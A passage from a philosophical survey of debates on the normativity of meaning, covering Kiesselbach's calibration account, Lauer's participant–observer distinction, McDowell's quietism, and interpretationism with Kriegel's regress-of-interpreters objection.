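The circular rule modelled on Rosen's Vermeer statement allowed every assignment of "correct" and "incorrect" to the pupil's numbers. The traders' rule of adjustment is equally permissive on its own. If all three value the note at the same amount, whether 2, 5 or nothing, none of them adjusts. They settle at 2 because they began at 1, 2 and 3. A circular definition specifies no starting guess, whereas a practice starts from what people are actually disposed to do. Kiesselbach is therefore right that a circle in a practice can exclude possibilities that a circular definition leaves open.

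However, neither the starting valuations nor the rule of adjustment is normative. Someone who knew them could calculate the settling point without having the concept of correctness, so the first horn of the dilemma seems to apply again. The model predicts that a trader who still wants three loaves for a note will find no buyers, but not that he *ought* to want two. Reinikainen (2020), in *Meaning Still not Normative*, asks a similar question about Kiesselbach's account of language. If two speakers can decide between them how a norm applies, how does the norm differ from the sum of their attitudes? The same question arises for the model, because its settling point is just the average of the traders' valuations.

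The model also represents each disposition as a single number, which obscures the gerrymandering problem. A year of trades at two loaves fits many norms about what to charge next year. Two loaves is halfway between one and three, but it is unclear what would be halfway between two ways of using "green". We can't say that speakers are converging on one use unless we know which uses are similar. Haugeland's clusters needed a measure of similarity for the same reason.

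Kiesselbach can respond with his second premise. An observer who calculates that the traders will settle at 2 is making a prediction. On Kiesselbach's view, someone who says that the note is worth two loaves shows that she is prepared to trade at that rate and influences others to do the same, which no prediction does, however accurate. In his 2020 paper, he accepts that we can describe in non-normative terms what people do when they make normative statements. For example, a speaker compares her dispositions with those of her peers, and then either adapts to them or signals that they should adapt to her. But this description is not a translation of what she says.

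The second premise explains why talk of value is not just talk of settling points, but it does not make the norm more determinate. The theorist's claim changed the result from 2 to 1.75 only by adding a fourth number to the calculation. If the dispositions of three people fit indefinitely many norms, those of four people will too. The premise therefore helps only someone who is willing to stop asking which norm the dispositions determine and to speak as a participant.

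### Tea for water

Kiesselbach's second example is about meaning. A customer in a restaurant orders water, and the waiter brings tea. When she complains, he looks puzzled and says that she has got water. She asks whether by "water" he means any liquid that is at least 99 per cent H₂O, and he says yes.

People say odd things for different reasons. Someone who talks about the "Sahara Dessert" has mixed up two words, while someone who calls dolphins majestic fish has a fact wrong. Kiesselbach thinks speakers ask one another what they mean partly to tell such cases apart. The waiter knows what is in the cup, so the problem is probably how he uses the word "water".

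The customer can now say that in a restaurant, "water" means clear H₂O. If the waiter goes along with this, he will bring her water the next time she orders it, and will say "water or tea" to her for what he used to call "water". Her statement has then helped make itself true, at least between the two of them. But she could also give in and order "cold bottled H₂O without anything added". Tea would then count as "water" in their conversation, and the waiter's statement would have helped make itself true.

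Two people can adapt to each other with little effort. But if the customer adopts the waiter's usage while everyone else in the restaurant talks normally, the language splits in two, and everyone has to keep track of both versions. It is usually better to tell the waiter that he is wrong. In the shorter paper, Kiesselbach accepts the consequence that whether a statement about meaning is appropriate depends on which conversation is relevant, for example the one among all English speakers or the one between the customer and the waiter.

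The teacher could similarly agree to use "+2" as the pupil does, and then 1004 would be correct between them. Kiesselbach therefore needs to distinguish a pupil who makes a mistake from one who is following another rule. He says it is unstable to interpret someone as following a norm while making persistent and wide-ranging mistakes, unless she can be rationally convinced of them or they have a cause such as colour blindness. So a pupil who looks again and admits he slipped was probably adding 2, and one who never admits it was probably following another rule. This seems a fair description of how interpreters proceed. But it uses a normative term, "rationally", since a pupil whom the teacher has bullied into agreeing has not been rationally convinced.

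### Knowledge, gold and counting

One of three worries Kiesselbach discusses is that his account blurs the line between knowing facts and knowing what words mean. "Chanterelles never grow on wood" looks like a fact about mushrooms, whereas "chanterelles are mushrooms" looks like part of what the word means. If speakers settle both by adjusting to one another, the difference seems to disappear. Kiesselbach replies that followers of Brandom should not expect a sharp line. Any sentence that is informative in one conversation can be used in another to settle what people mean, depending on what else they take for granted. He admits that he has not argued for this view of language and that his reply will convince only people who already hold it.

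Another worry comes from *semantic externalism*, the view that speakers do not fully control what their words mean. Externalists such as Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam hold that Archimedes' word for gold referred to the same metal as ours, although he did not know that gold atoms have 79 protons. If the structure of the metal determines what the word refers to, meaning does not seem to be a product of people's interactions. Kiesselbach answers that speakers implicitly defer to experts, including future ones. When Archimedes talked about gold, he left it partly to later metallurgists to settle what he was referring to. On this reading, everything that determines meaning is accessible to some speaker, though not to every speaker.

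This allows for Archimedes' ignorance, but an externalist may object that it gets the order of explanation wrong. People defer to metallurgists because they expect them to *find out* which things are gold. If metallurgists could settle the question by agreeing among themselves, people would have less reason to defer to them.

Kiesselbach thinks the main worry may be that norms cover infinitely many cases. When he says that 1004 does not belong after 1000 in the teacher's series, he exhibits an attitude that helps make it inappropriate to count 1004 as part of "the teacher's series". But this attitude also covers endlessly many other steps, so the original problem seems to arise for him too. He replies that dispositions with endless reach are not puzzling, since clocks and computers have them, if we allow for machines wearing out and sometimes going wrong. In his view, Wittgenstein's question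 was how we can describe people as trying to count but making mistakes.

Kiesselbach gives the example of someone who counts from 28,763,542 straight to 28,763,544. He knows that this step is wrong partly because, like a computer, he can keep adding 1, remember the result, and check whether a particular step has been made. His attitude is then part of the system that makes the step incorrect. "Quounting" is the same as counting except that it allows this step. Kiesselbach thinks the history of customs and their natural selection explains why people count rather than quount.

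Clocks support him less than he suggests. Suppose a clock with a worn cog jumps two minutes ahead at ten past four every afternoon. It is disposed to jump, and we call this a fault because we know what clocks are for. If we knew only its dispositions, we could just as well take the jump to be part of the rule it follows. Reinikainen (2024), in *Making Meaning*, argues that nobody has found a successful direct solution to this problem, which arises because a speaker's dispositions are finite.

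In 2020, Kiesselbach himself raised a similar worry when he doubted that definite psychological states, such as attitudes, could ground the norms of language, which are indefinite by nature. His reply to the worry about infinity faces the same doubt if he means that dispositions determine the norm. He can avoid this doubt by saying that he is describing how participants judge one another's counting, but then computers and clocks do not support his reply.

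### Normative talk as calibration

Kiesselbach concludes that people use normative vocabulary to *calibrate* their dispositions, or bring them into line with one another. Traders can then use money to exchange goods, and speakers can use words to talk about the world. This fits the familiar fact that the more people already agree, the less normative talk they need.

Kiesselbach (2014), in *The Normativity of Meaning*, uses this idea to answer a common objection. The objection is that if a norm is part of what gives a word its meaning, someone who breaks the norm has done nothing wrong, because she has only used the word with another meaning. Kiesselbach replies that a word's meaning depends on which norms *apply* to the speaker, not on whether she follows them. Someone who calls Rex a dog but denies that he is an animal can still mean dog by "dog". Others may tell her that if she calls him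 a dog, she ought to be prepared to call him an animal. In saying this, they both state a norm for the word and tell her how to use it.

A norm applies to a speaker, according to Kiesselbach, only if she has done something to bind herself to it or to the practice as a whole. Reinikainen argues that this leads back into a circle:

1. Only someone who belongs to the practice, because she has consented to it, can be appropriately assessed by its norms.
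2. Who belongs to the practice is itself a matter of appropriate assessment by those norms.
3. Appropriate assessment therefore decides what counts as appropriately assessing someone as a member.

He also denies that agreement shows an assessment is appropriate. Suppose a colour-blind man asks his friend for a red apple, and the distracted friend brings him a green one, which he happily eats. The conversation goes smoothly although both have made a mistake.

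In his reply, Kiesselbach again places the circle in the practice. A listener provisionally treats a speaker as bound by certain norms, then checks this interpretation against what the speaker goes on to do. If the speaker cooperates, she can use calibration to suggest how the listener should interpret her, and she is interpreting the listener at the same time. A theorist's interpretations have no special authority and may compete with theirs.

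Kiesselbach adds that such an interpretation can fail. Someone might insist that dogs are "plants". A patient listener could take the word to mean living things, and then physical objects once he calls stones "plants" too. When he extends it to numbers and sonatas, she will probably give up trying to interpret him.

Such failures show that the circle does not make every interpretation look right. But Kiesselbach also says that a breakdown is evidence of a faulty interpretation, while the absence of a breakdown is not evidence of a correct interpretation. He can therefore accept Reinikainen's story about the apple, but then a correct interpretation requires more than keeping a conversation going. Convergence between speakers does not explain what more it requires. Kiesselbach also needs such an explanation for his claim that a whole community can go wrong by its own standards.

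### From explanation to elucidation

Near the end of his 2012 paper, Kiesselbach says that the defence has changed the kind of account he is giving. He began by trying to explain how people can be committed to norms, based on facts about their practical attitudes. But if claims about commitments exhibit those same attitudes, he now thinks this was a bad question, and a better one is what people do when they make such claims. His account now *elucidates* a region of discourse rather than explaining a phenomenon.

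Kiesselbach thinks this account still tells us more than Wittgenstein, who wanted only to remind people how they ordinarily use words. Speakers do not know just from speaking their language that their normative remarks add up to a system of mutual adjustment. John McDowell recommends something like a shrug in response to philosophical puzzlement about meaning. Kiesselbach agrees that philosophers should not measure a practice by standards its participants could never know, but sees no harm in describing how meaning arises from what people do together.

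Rosen objected to a circular explanation, so this change weakens his objection. It also means that Kiesselbach defends less than Brandom promised, because he describes what people do when they call something correct but no longer says what being correct consists in. He would say that nothing worth explaining remains. That is harder to accept given his own claim that we can, in a sense, explain the value of a banknote by people's dispositions, since it is natural to ask for the same kind of explanation of meaning.

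### Who takes part

Kiesselbach ends by proposing that to say a being has intentionality is to say that it is an actual or potential participant in practices that lend themselves to the social calibration of attitudes, such as trading and conversation. He allows for different kinds of intentionality, corresponding to different practices, and reserves a special place for beings that have mastered normative talk itself.

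The requirements for being a speaker are higher. When a speaker says what a word means, she helps to make it appropriate for others to use it that way. Kiesselbach concludes that we should not call something a speaker unless we are prepared to give it this authority over how we talk. Customers give the waiter some of this authority when they adopt his use of "water", but nobody would change how they talk because of a parrot. An all-knowing Martian that could predict every human remark would probably lack it too, if it could not join in human practices.

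Much depends on the word "potential". A baby will learn to talk, and a castaway would talk again if a ship came. A dog will never discuss what "fetch" means, but it can play fetch with its owner, and each adjusts to what the other does. The thesis seems to imply that the dog has a kind of intentionality if their game lends itself to calibration. Kiesselbach adds that to attribute an intentional state to a being is to enter a practice of calibration with other observers and, depending on the kind of state, with the being itself. If someone says that the dog wants the ball, another observer may disagree, or the dog may drop the ball and walk away.

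## The reply that participants and observers need different vocabularies

Kiesselbach treats everyone who theorises about a practice as a participant in it, but Lauer leaves room for an observer who describes the practice without joining in. Lauer thinks such an observer can learn a good deal, but not what the practitioners mean by their words. On his view, the charge of circularity arises when we expect an observer to answer a question that only a participant can answer.

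### Three conditions on full intentionality

People can describe almost anything in terms of beliefs and desires, for example by saying that a thermostat believes the room is cold and wants it warmer. Lauer sets this loose use aside. He holds that a being has full intentionality only if such terms are essential to specifying what it does. An account of full intentionality has to meet three conditions, which he calls rationality, objectivity and self-consciousness.

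A being is rational only if its states count as reasons. When we say that Omar doubts Ruth because he remembers the stump, we cite a memory that counts as a reason for doubting her. A belief's identity depends on the inferences that lead to it and from it, so the account has to explain what kind of activity inferring is.

A claim is objective only if everyone could be wrong about it. The norms of folk dancing depend only on what the dancers agree on, so if they all agree that a dance starts on the left foot, it does. But the claim that chanterelles are safe to eat could be false even if everyone agreed with it forever.

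Self-consciousness requires that a being understand the norms that apply to it. The sentences in a book or on the screen of an information system have contents, and readers can judge whether they are true. Lauer points out that these are not contents *for* the book or the system. A being with a mind must also be able to hold itself to norms and to ascribe intentional states to itself.

Lauer calls norms that meet all three conditions *genuine normativity*. Following Davidson, he thinks a practice that meets one condition must meet the others too.

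### Saying what counts as playing tennis

Lauer reads Brandom as trying to say, in terms other than those of meaning, what people must do to count as meaning something. This is more modest than trying to translate talk about meaning into those terms. Lauer compares it with tennis, where someone who says what counts as a proper serve, or as winning a set, is not thereby playing.

A theorist can use one vocabulary to specify what a person must do to count as using another, without translating the person's words. The theorist's vocabulary may even be too weak to express what the person says. Brandom calls this *expressive bootstrapping* in *Between Saying and Doing* (2008).

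One of Brandom's examples concerns the words "I", "here" and "now". We can state a rule for them without using any of them: a speaker may say "it is raining here now" if and only if it is raining at the place and time at which she speaks. But we cannot translate sentences that contain these words into sentences that don't. In *The Problem of the Essential Indexical* (1979), John Perry describes following a trail of sugar around a supermarket, looking for the shopper with the torn sack, until he realised that he was that shopper. He already knew that the shopper with the torn sack was making a mess, but no description of a shopper would have told him what he then came to believe, "I am making a mess".

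Brandom's project applies the same idea to language as a whole. He wants to say what a community must do to count as talking, using normative terms but no semantic ones. If he succeeded, an observer could tell that strangers were talking even if she didn't know what they were saying. Lauer compares her to a future neurophysiologist who can tell from an animal's brain that it is in pain but does not know what the pain feels like.

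Expressive bootstrapping of this kind starts from normative words, so it could succeed and still leave norms unexplained. Rosen's objection is about norms, so to answer it Lauer has to say what an observer's description of norms amounts to.

### Four stages of Brandom's account

Lauer goes through *Making It Explicit* asking at each stage whether a practice could fit Brandom's description without being a language. The stages are cumulative, and his examples show what is still missing at each one:

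| What the description adds | A practice that fits without being a language |
|---|---|
| Dispositions to copy others and suppress deviation | Hens keeping up a pecking order |
| Commitments and entitlements that players track and enforce by changing one another's statuses | Chess |
| Moves that respond to what players perceive and lead to action | Football |
| Moves built from parts that players can recombine, with separate scores for what a player acknowledges and what follows from it | Disputed |

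Haugeland's conformists stop at the first stage, and they cannot all be wrong about a norm. Chess players keep track of what each move permits and forbids, but moving a bishop is neither true nor false. A footballer who passes to a running teammate responds to what she sees and changes what the others should do next, but she has not said anything.

Brandom claims to have explained how performances get their content by the end of the third stage, but he speaks of a game of giving and asking for reasons from the start. Lauer thinks this begs the question and treats the phrase as a promise of a later explanation. The problem also affects the second half of the book, where Brandom identifies names and predicates by breaking assertions into parts. If the moves in the game are not yet assertions, their parts are not yet names. Lauer concludes that Brandom must justify both descriptions together,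 that of the moves as assertions and that of their parts as names.

In the last stage, Omar keeps two registers on Ruth. Lauer argues that anyone who keeps score this way must treat all the players, herself included, as bound by more than they acknowledge. So the players themselves distinguish being right from being thought right. Lauer infers that they treat their moves as true or false and one another as thinkers.

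This inference is questionable, because everyone at a football match, including the referee, may wrongly think that the ball crossed the line. The players treat the goal as something they could all be wrong about, but a goal is not a statement. Lauer can answer that players who worry about such mistakes have beliefs about the ball and are therefore thinkers. This is plausible, but Lauer would then be crediting the players with thoughts from the start, when Brandom was supposed to show how creatures come to have thoughts.

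### What the observer's record leaves out

Suppose an observer of the conversation about the mushroom records what Ruth takes herself to be committed to and what Omar takes Ruth to be committed to. The notes contain nothing about what Ruth is *really* committed to. To the observer, the distinction that matters to Ruth and Omar is only a difference between their attitudes. Critics conclude that Brandom has explained the appearance of objective norms but not the norms themselves. McDowell similarly objects that a practice could have all this structure and still be "just a game".

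Lauer finds this conclusion suspicious because, if the critics are right, there could be beings who consistently but mistakenly take themselves to be thinkers. He considers that unintelligible, since a being that thinks it is thinking is thinking. This argument seems too quick, because a critic who doubts that the scorekeepers have thoughts will also doubt that they *take* themselves to be anything. On the critic's description, these creatures only respond to one another in complicated ways, so none of them is under an illusion.

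His other argument is stronger. A visitor from space who watched human beings would find just what the observer found when she watched Ruth and Omar. But if he concluded that people were playing an elaborate but meaningless game, he would be missing something real. So a record that contains no objective norms is not evidence that there are none. This will persuade anyone who is sure that people mean things by their words, but not the sceptic in Kripke's book, who thinks the visitor has missed nothing.

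Lauer concludes that the observer has to become an interpreter, which he calls *going native*, because adding detail to the record will not help. In the classroom, she can report that the teacher crosses out 1004, that the pupil protests, and that both behave as if one of them must be mistaken. To say that 1004 *is* wrong, she has to continue the series herself, which is doing arithmetic and not just reporting on it. On Lauer's reading, Brandom takes this step in his last chapter, when he counts the interpreter as one of us. Lauer compares norms with other people's minds, which Stanley Cavell thinks we have to acknowledge and cannot know in the way we know turkeys and trees.

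### The diving platform

Peter Grönert and Sebastian Rödl argue that this step makes the account circular. The interpreter judges the pupil by her own standard because she takes it to be correct, not just because it is hers, and she would revise it if she found a mistake. So she must already understand the difference between a normative status and an attitude, which is the difference Brandom set out to explain.

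Lauer replies that the critics assume an account must be either reductive or circular. He compares the observer's position to a diving platform in the middle of a crowded pool. From the platform, a person can see the shape of the pool and patterns in the swimmers' movements that nobody in the water can see. She cannot swim from there, but she can jump back in. In the same way, the interpreter can observe herself at other times and see that, when she appealed to objective norms, she was only taking up certain attitudes. Nobody can take the participant's stance and the observer's stance at once. Lauer thinks that being a rational animal consists in being able to move between them, and that neither can replace the other. The problem of getting from attitudes to norms then dissolves, because it came from looking for norms in the observer's description.

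Lauer says that the view from the platform explains away the mystery of how the interpreter can appeal to objective norms. But he also says that, seen from there, attitudes are all there is. If this means that nothing else exists, he has reduced norms to attitudes. If it means that an observer's vocabulary can describe only attitudes, norms may still exist, but the observer has explained why people *talk* about norms and not what makes a norm binding. The second reading fits the rest of his paper better.

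There may also be positions between participant and detached observer. In *The Concept of Law* (1961), the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart describes an observer who treats a red traffic light only as a sign that cars will probably stop, whereas drivers treat it as a signal *to* stop. Hart adds that someone can report that the drivers accept a rule without accepting it herself. Lauer's observer seems to do this when she says that there are objective norms *for* the practitioners. Her report isn't purely descriptive, because it uses the idea of accepting a rule, which she presumably learned in a practice of her own.

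### McDowell's quietism

In *Mind and World* (1994), McDowell uses the phrase "from sideways on" for the attempt to look at a practice from outside, without relying on any understanding of what the participants think and say. McDowell believes philosophers should give up this attempt and the theories of meaning that depend on it, a position known as *quietism*. He reads Wittgenstein as defending the ordinary view of what it is to grasp a rule. On this view, the teacher meant the pupil to write 1002, and anyone who has learned to add can see that 1004 is wrong.

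In *Horse Whispering*, Kieran Setiya credits McDowell with an insight about questions of the form "How is this so much as possible?" They sound like requests for a theory, but they come from a frame of mind in which some assumption makes the thing look impossible. McDowell's remedy is to find that assumption. For norms, it might be that only what we can describe without normative terms is real. Someone who gives up this assumption no longer needs a theory of how norms get into the world.

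Lauer questions the same assumption but does not become a quietist, because he thinks the observer's view is worth having. Kiesselbach takes a similar middle position and sees no harm in a theory of how meaning arises.

Kiesselbach (2014), in *Zwischen Analytischem Pragmatismus und Quietismus*, traces the disagreement between Brandom and McDowell to the value of explaining a practice by reconstructing it from simple rules. Brandom thinks such explanations can help us understand the practice better. Long division, an example from *Between Saying and Doing*, supports him. A child who can already multiply and subtract needs to learn only the order of the steps, and anyone who sees this understands better how people divide large numbers. A quietist can reply that multiplying and subtracting can themselves be done correctly or incorrectly. The example derives one norm-governed ability from others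 and does not show where norms come from.

### The Martian who predicts every remark

Kiesselbach's Martian has enormous powers of calculation and knows the location of every particle on and around the Earth over a long period. It can even predict what people will say about the meanings of words, and it can quote dictionary entries, so in one sense it knows what "water" means, as a game show contestant might. Kiesselbach holds that in another sense it probably does not, because its inhuman nature keeps it out of the practices in which people correct one another's use of words. It could acquire this knowledge only by becoming more like us.

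Lauer's observer can join the conversation whenever she likes, but the Martian cannot. The Martian example therefore raises the question of whether someone who can never take part is missing a *fact*. Kiesselbach ties knowledge of meaning to having a say in how people use words. But a scholar of Sumerian may know what a word on a clay tablet meant, although no Sumerian speakers are left for her to correct. Kiesselbach can reply that the scholar could have joined in if she had lived at the time, so the Sumerian example counts only against the stronger claim that knowing what a word means requires actually taking part.

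A dispute about colour suggests another answer. Frank Jackson (1982) imagined a scientist, Mary, who knows every physical fact about colour vision but has always lived in a black-and-white room. Jackson thought at the time that she would learn a new fact when she first saw red. Laurence Nemirow and David Lewis replied that she would gain only abilities, such as recognising and imagining red. The Martian may likewise know every fact about what speakers' words mean, but lack an ability and a standing among those speakers.

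Whether the Martian could know all these facts depends on how the earlier dispute about regularities is resolved. If evolutionary history or naturalness determines which norm people follow, a Martian with complete information could work out what they mean. If no natural fact determines the norm, the Martian's calculations will leave indefinitely many norms open. Kiesselbach's example illustrates the second possibility but is not an independent argument for it.

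### Whether an explanation must work from outside

Lauer, Kiesselbach and McDowell deny that an explanation of meaning has to satisfy someone who takes part in no normative practice. Their best argument is that such a person could not use an explanation. To understand one, she must be able to tell whether it follows from the evidence and whether it conflicts with her other beliefs, which already involves judging what is correct. It does not seem fair to test a theory by a demand that nobody could be in a position to make.

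The best reply distinguishes the person who gives an explanation from the words she uses in it. A biologist is alive, but she can explain how cells divide without assuming what it is to be alive. Similarly, every theorist of norms follows norms, but that does not mean her explanation must use normative terms. There was also a time before any creature followed norms, and it seems reasonable to ask, in terms that apply to that time, what changed.

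Lauer can answer that saying what is correct, unlike saying what is alive, involves taking a side. An observer who says that 1004 is wrong has sided with the teacher, and she could not do that just by listing other people's attitudes. This seems right about the act of calling something wrong, but it does not show that what *makes* a thing wrong cannot be described. For example, someone who calls an act cruel usually condemns it, but she can describe the suffering that makes it cruel without condemning anyone.

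Dissolving the problem also means abandoning Brandom's aim of explaining statuses by attitudes. Grönert thinks Brandom's final position amounts to rejecting his original approach. Lauer answers that Brandom never needed a reduction, only a description that would let an observer recognise a practice as a language. But Lauer also says that no outside description, however detailed, could give the visitor from space sufficient reason to say that people really are talking. He can reconcile these claims only by weakening the first, so that the observer recognises only that members of the practice treat one another as talking. Philosophers who believe biological functions or natural properties can select a norm will think Lauer gave up the stronger claim too soon.

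## Interpretationism and the regress of interpreters

Lauer's observer has to join a practice before she can say what its members mean. Donald Davidson and Daniel Dennett also start with an outside observer, but they expect her to work out what people believe and mean. They hold that there is nothing more to believing or meaning something than what such an interpreter could work out. Critics ask what gives the interpreter's own thoughts their content.

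### Radical interpretation

In *Radical Interpretation* (1973), Davidson asked what knowledge would enable someone to interpret a speaker whose language and attitudes were entirely unknown to her. He adapted the question from W. V. Quine, who had imagined a linguist compiling a translation manual. A manual pairs the sentences of two languages, and a person could use it without understanding either language. Davidson's interpreter needs a theory that gives the conditions under which each of the speaker's sentences is true.

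Suppose the speaker is called Kurt, and the interpreter can tell which sentences he holds true. She proceeds roughly as follows.

1. She notes when Kurt accepts each sentence. He usually accepts "Es regnet" when it is raining near him, and seldom at other times.
2. She cannot read the meaning of the sentence off this record, because Kurt accepts it partly because of what it means and partly because of what he believes. If he mistakes a neighbour's sprinkler for rain, he will accept it on a dry day.
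3. To separate meaning from belief, she assumes that most of what Kurt holds true is true by her own standards, and that his beliefs are largely consistent. This is the principle of charity.
4. She can now suppose that "Es regnet" is true when Kurt says it if and only if it is raining near him.
5. She tests this hypothesis against other sentences containing the same words, and revises her theory until it makes sense of Kurt's speech as a whole. The sprinkler then counts as a case of false belief.

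Davidson held that a fully informed interpreter could learn everything there is to learn about what a speaker means and believes. Byrne, in *Interpretivism*, doubts that Davidson should include the speaker's "holdings true" in the interpreter's data, because holding a sentence true is already an attitude with a content. If meaning must be recoverable from sounds and movements that anyone can observe, as Davidson seems to think, the interpreter should start from those.

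### The intentional stance

Dennett's interpreter wants to predict what a system will do. She could predict it from the laws of physics, which Dennett calls taking the physical stance, or from how the system is designed to work, which he calls taking the design stance. For people and chess computers, both methods are usually too laborious. The intentional stance is quicker, because she only has to work out what the system ought to believe given its situation and what it ought to want given its needs, and then expect it to act accordingly.

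In "True Believers", Dennett says that someone believes a proposition if it appears as a belief in "the best (most predictive) interpretation" of her. He adds a restriction to exclude trivial cases. We could say that a lectern wants to stay where it is and believes it can do so by keeping still, but we learn nothing about the lectern from this that we could not easily have predicted otherwise.

Davidson thinks that meaning and belief jointly depend on a theory of the speaker's language, and that only creatures with a language have beliefs. Dennett thinks that belief depends on whether attributing it helps to predict behaviour, so animals and some machines can have beliefs too. Neither requires the interpreter to examine the subject's internal workings.

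### Byrne's Ideal Interpreter

Byrne combines the two views in one formula:

- A person believes that p if and only if a suitably informed Ideal Interpreter would be disposed to attribute to her the belief that p.

Interpretivism, in his sense, is the claim that we can know every statement of this form to be true just by reflecting on what belief is. The Ideal Interpreter is an idealised human being who must start with no knowledge of the person's attitudes, since the formula would otherwise be trivial.

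Byrne thinks Dennett and Davidson need different interpreters. Dennett's is a *Homely Interpreter*, who judges people as we ordinarily do but never loses concentration or misapplies our tacit rules. She has to see the person, at least on film, just as a critic cannot judge a painting's beauty from a list of where the patches of colour are. Davidson's *Radical Interpreter* could work in a laboratory from a written record of sentences and circumstances.

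The interpreter is herself a believer, so facts about belief appear on both sides of the formula. Byrne concludes that the formula is only a claim that its two sides always go together, where neither has to be more basic, and not an account of what having a belief *consists in*.

### Kriegel's regress or circle

Many interpretationists want to claim more than this. Krzysztof Poslajko describes their basic idea as that there would be no mental states without the practice of interpretation. Uriah Kriegel (2010), in *Interpretation*, argues that such a view leads to a regress or a circle. He targets the thesis that having an intentional property, such as believing that it is raining, is nothing more than being best interpreted as having it. The argument goes as follows for three people.

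1. Asha believes that it is raining.
2. According to interpretationism, she has this belief because an interpreter, Boris, takes her to have it.
3. Taking someone to have a belief is itself an intentional state. Boris's state is about Asha, and he could be wrong about her.
4. Interpretationism therefore applies to Boris as well. He is in this state because Carmen takes him to be in it.
5. Carmen's state needs an interpreter for the same reason, and so does that interpreter's.
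6. The chain must go on for ever, return to an earlier state, or stop at a state that has its content without an interpreter.

If the chain stops, some intentional states do not depend on interpretation, so the thesis is false. An interpretationist may therefore prefer one of the other possibilities.

An endless chain of interpreters would not settle what Asha believes. In such a chain, Boris believes that Asha believes it is raining, Carmen believes that Boris believes this, and so on. If we replace "raining" with "snowing" at every level, each attribution still matches the state it is about. The chain fits both beliefs equally well, much as the circular rule for "correct" did not determine whether 1002 or 1004 was right.

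Making the chain return to its starting point is also harder than it seems. There are finitely many people, so an endless chain of actual interpreters would have to reuse some of them. Suppose Asha believes that it is raining, Boris interprets Asha, Carmen interprets Boris, and Asha interprets Carmen. Asha then believes that Carmen believes that Boris believes that Asha believes that it is raining, which is not the belief she started with. If each interpreter spells out in full what she attributes, the contents get longer at every step and no state ever recurs. A small group would then need infinitely many thoughts, but few people can keep track of more than about five levels of nested belief.

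A circle of states is possible if people interpret one another as wholes, as Davidson thinks they must. By interpreting Asha, Boris would give her all her thoughts at once, including her thoughts about him, and her thoughts about him would give him his own. They would be like Eve and Finn, who had admitted only each other to the club.

### Possible interpreters

Almost everyone agrees that Asha can have beliefs that nobody has attributed to her, just as a castaway has beliefs even if nobody ever finds him. Cameron (2013), in *Aliens, Dreams and Strange Machines*, therefore holds that a being has a thought if and only if it is *interpretable* as having it. This requires enough evidence for the thought, either in the being's actual situation and actions or in at least one suitable situation it might have been in. A dreamer who lies still can meet this condition because she could have woken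 up and told us the dream.

This removes the need for infinitely many actual interpreters, but not obviously the dependence of one content on another. According to interpretationism, an Ideal Interpreter's judgement about Asha would have its content because the interpreter too is interpretable in a certain way, so the chain of dependence now runs through possible interpreters.

An interpretationist can avoid this by adopting Byrne's formula and making no claim about what depends on what. Kriegel's argument then does not apply, but the formula no longer explains what having a belief is. Byrne thinks the formula is false anyway, partly because an interpreter would miss some beliefs. Suppose you are walking alone in a forest, deep in thought, and notice a rabbit in the grass. You do not react, and you forget it before the walk is over. You believed that there was a rabbit ahead, but nothing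 you did shows it.

Cameron can say that you would have mentioned the rabbit if you had met a hunter on the path. Byrne objects that an interpreter who knew a huge number of facts about what people *would* have done would no longer resemble a neighbour or an anthropologist, whereas philosophers have made interpretationism attractive by describing such familiar interpreters. The objection seems fair against an argument that starts from our everyday practice. It has less force against someone who uses "interpretable" to mean only that the actual and possible evidence supports one interpretation.

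Byrne also describes a person with extraordinary powers of perception who believes, on excellent evidence, that nobody is observing him. If an interpreter began to observe him, he would notice and lose the belief, so no Homely Interpreter could discover it. We could restrict the formula to people whom someone is interpreting, but then it would not tell us what anyone else believes.

### The best theory without an interpreter

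In his own *Radical Interpretation* (1974), David Lewis used an interpreter only as a way of asking how the physical facts about a man called Karl determine what Karl believes, desires and means. He was not asking how anyone could find this out. On a view of this kind, a person has the attitudes that the best theory of her assigns to her, whether or not anybody has thought of that theory. Since there need not be an interpreter, no interpreter's thoughts need explaining, and Kriegel's regress does not begin.

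The burden then falls on the word "best", because behaviour fits many theories. Suppose that Asha takes an umbrella to work. Let p be the probability she gives to rain, b the value she places on staying dry if it rains, and c the nuisance of carrying the umbrella. It makes sense for her to take it when p × b is greater than c. If c is 2, both of the following theories explain what she does:

- She thinks rain is likely and mildly dislikes getting wet: p = 0.8 and b = 5, so p × b = 4.
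- She thinks rain is unlikely and hates getting wet: p = 0.1 and b = 40, so p × b = 4.

Other choices would narrow the possibilities, but a theory can always fit them all by pairing strange desires with strange beliefs. Lewis therefore required the best theory to attribute beliefs that are reasonable given people's evidence and desires that make sense given their history. If Asha has just looked at a black sky, the first theory is better.

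J. R. G. Williams develops this approach in *The Metaphysics of Representation* (2020). He holds that the correct interpretation is the one that best rationalises what a person is disposed to do given her experience. He uses biological function to explain the contents of perception and of the intentions that guide bodily movement, so his theory starts from contents that do not depend on interpretation.

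Ball, in *Intentionality, Point of View, and the Role of the Interpreter*, agrees that the limits of an interpreter's knowledge should not limit what others can think. Bees see ultraviolet light, which we cannot see with the naked eye, but this is no reason to deny that they perceive it. Ball also argues that a correct interpretation of a lion would have to respect the lion's interests and not ours. But he thinks interpreters matter in a more general way, because every interpreter has an interest in truth, whatever else she cares about. Every agent has interests, and anyone interested in whether it is raining is thereby interested in whether it is *true* that it is raining. Ball thinks this interest in truth makes it appropriate for an interpreter to assign conditions under which others' thoughts are true.

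Ball's argument explains why interpreters use the notion of truth, but it does not clearly show that content *depends* on interpreters. Posłajko similarly doubts that interpreters are needed. He holds that beliefs exist in the undemanding sense that people often attribute them truly, and he sees no reason to add that they depend on interpretation. Mölder, in *Belief*, shares this view of existence but defends the role of interpretation against Posłajko. If Lewis and Williams are right that a best theory needs no interpreter, Posłajko's position is simpler, although it leaves open what makes an attribution true.

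### Conscious states with content of their own

Kriegel allows the chain to stop at conscious experience. According to defenders of *phenomenal intentionality*, an experience has content because of what it is like to have it. When Asha sees a red cup on her left, what her experience is like determines how the world would have to be for it to be accurate, without anyone interpreting her. Some philosophers say the same about conscious thoughts. In *The Sources of Intentionality* (2011), Kriegel restricts interpretationism to unconscious states. Asha still believes that Paris is in France when she is asleep, and on this view that is because an ideal interpreter would attribute the belief to her. The interpreter's own conscious states get their content from what it is like to have them.

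In *Consciousness Meets Lewisian Interpretation Theory*, Adam Pautz begins with the experience of the person whose beliefs are in question, rather than ending the chain with the interpreter's experience as Kriegel does. He keeps Lewis's idea that the best theory makes a person as reasonable as possible, and uses the contents of her experiences to specify what she has to be reasonable about. In the umbrella example, Asha's experience of a black sky makes it reasonable for her to expect rain.

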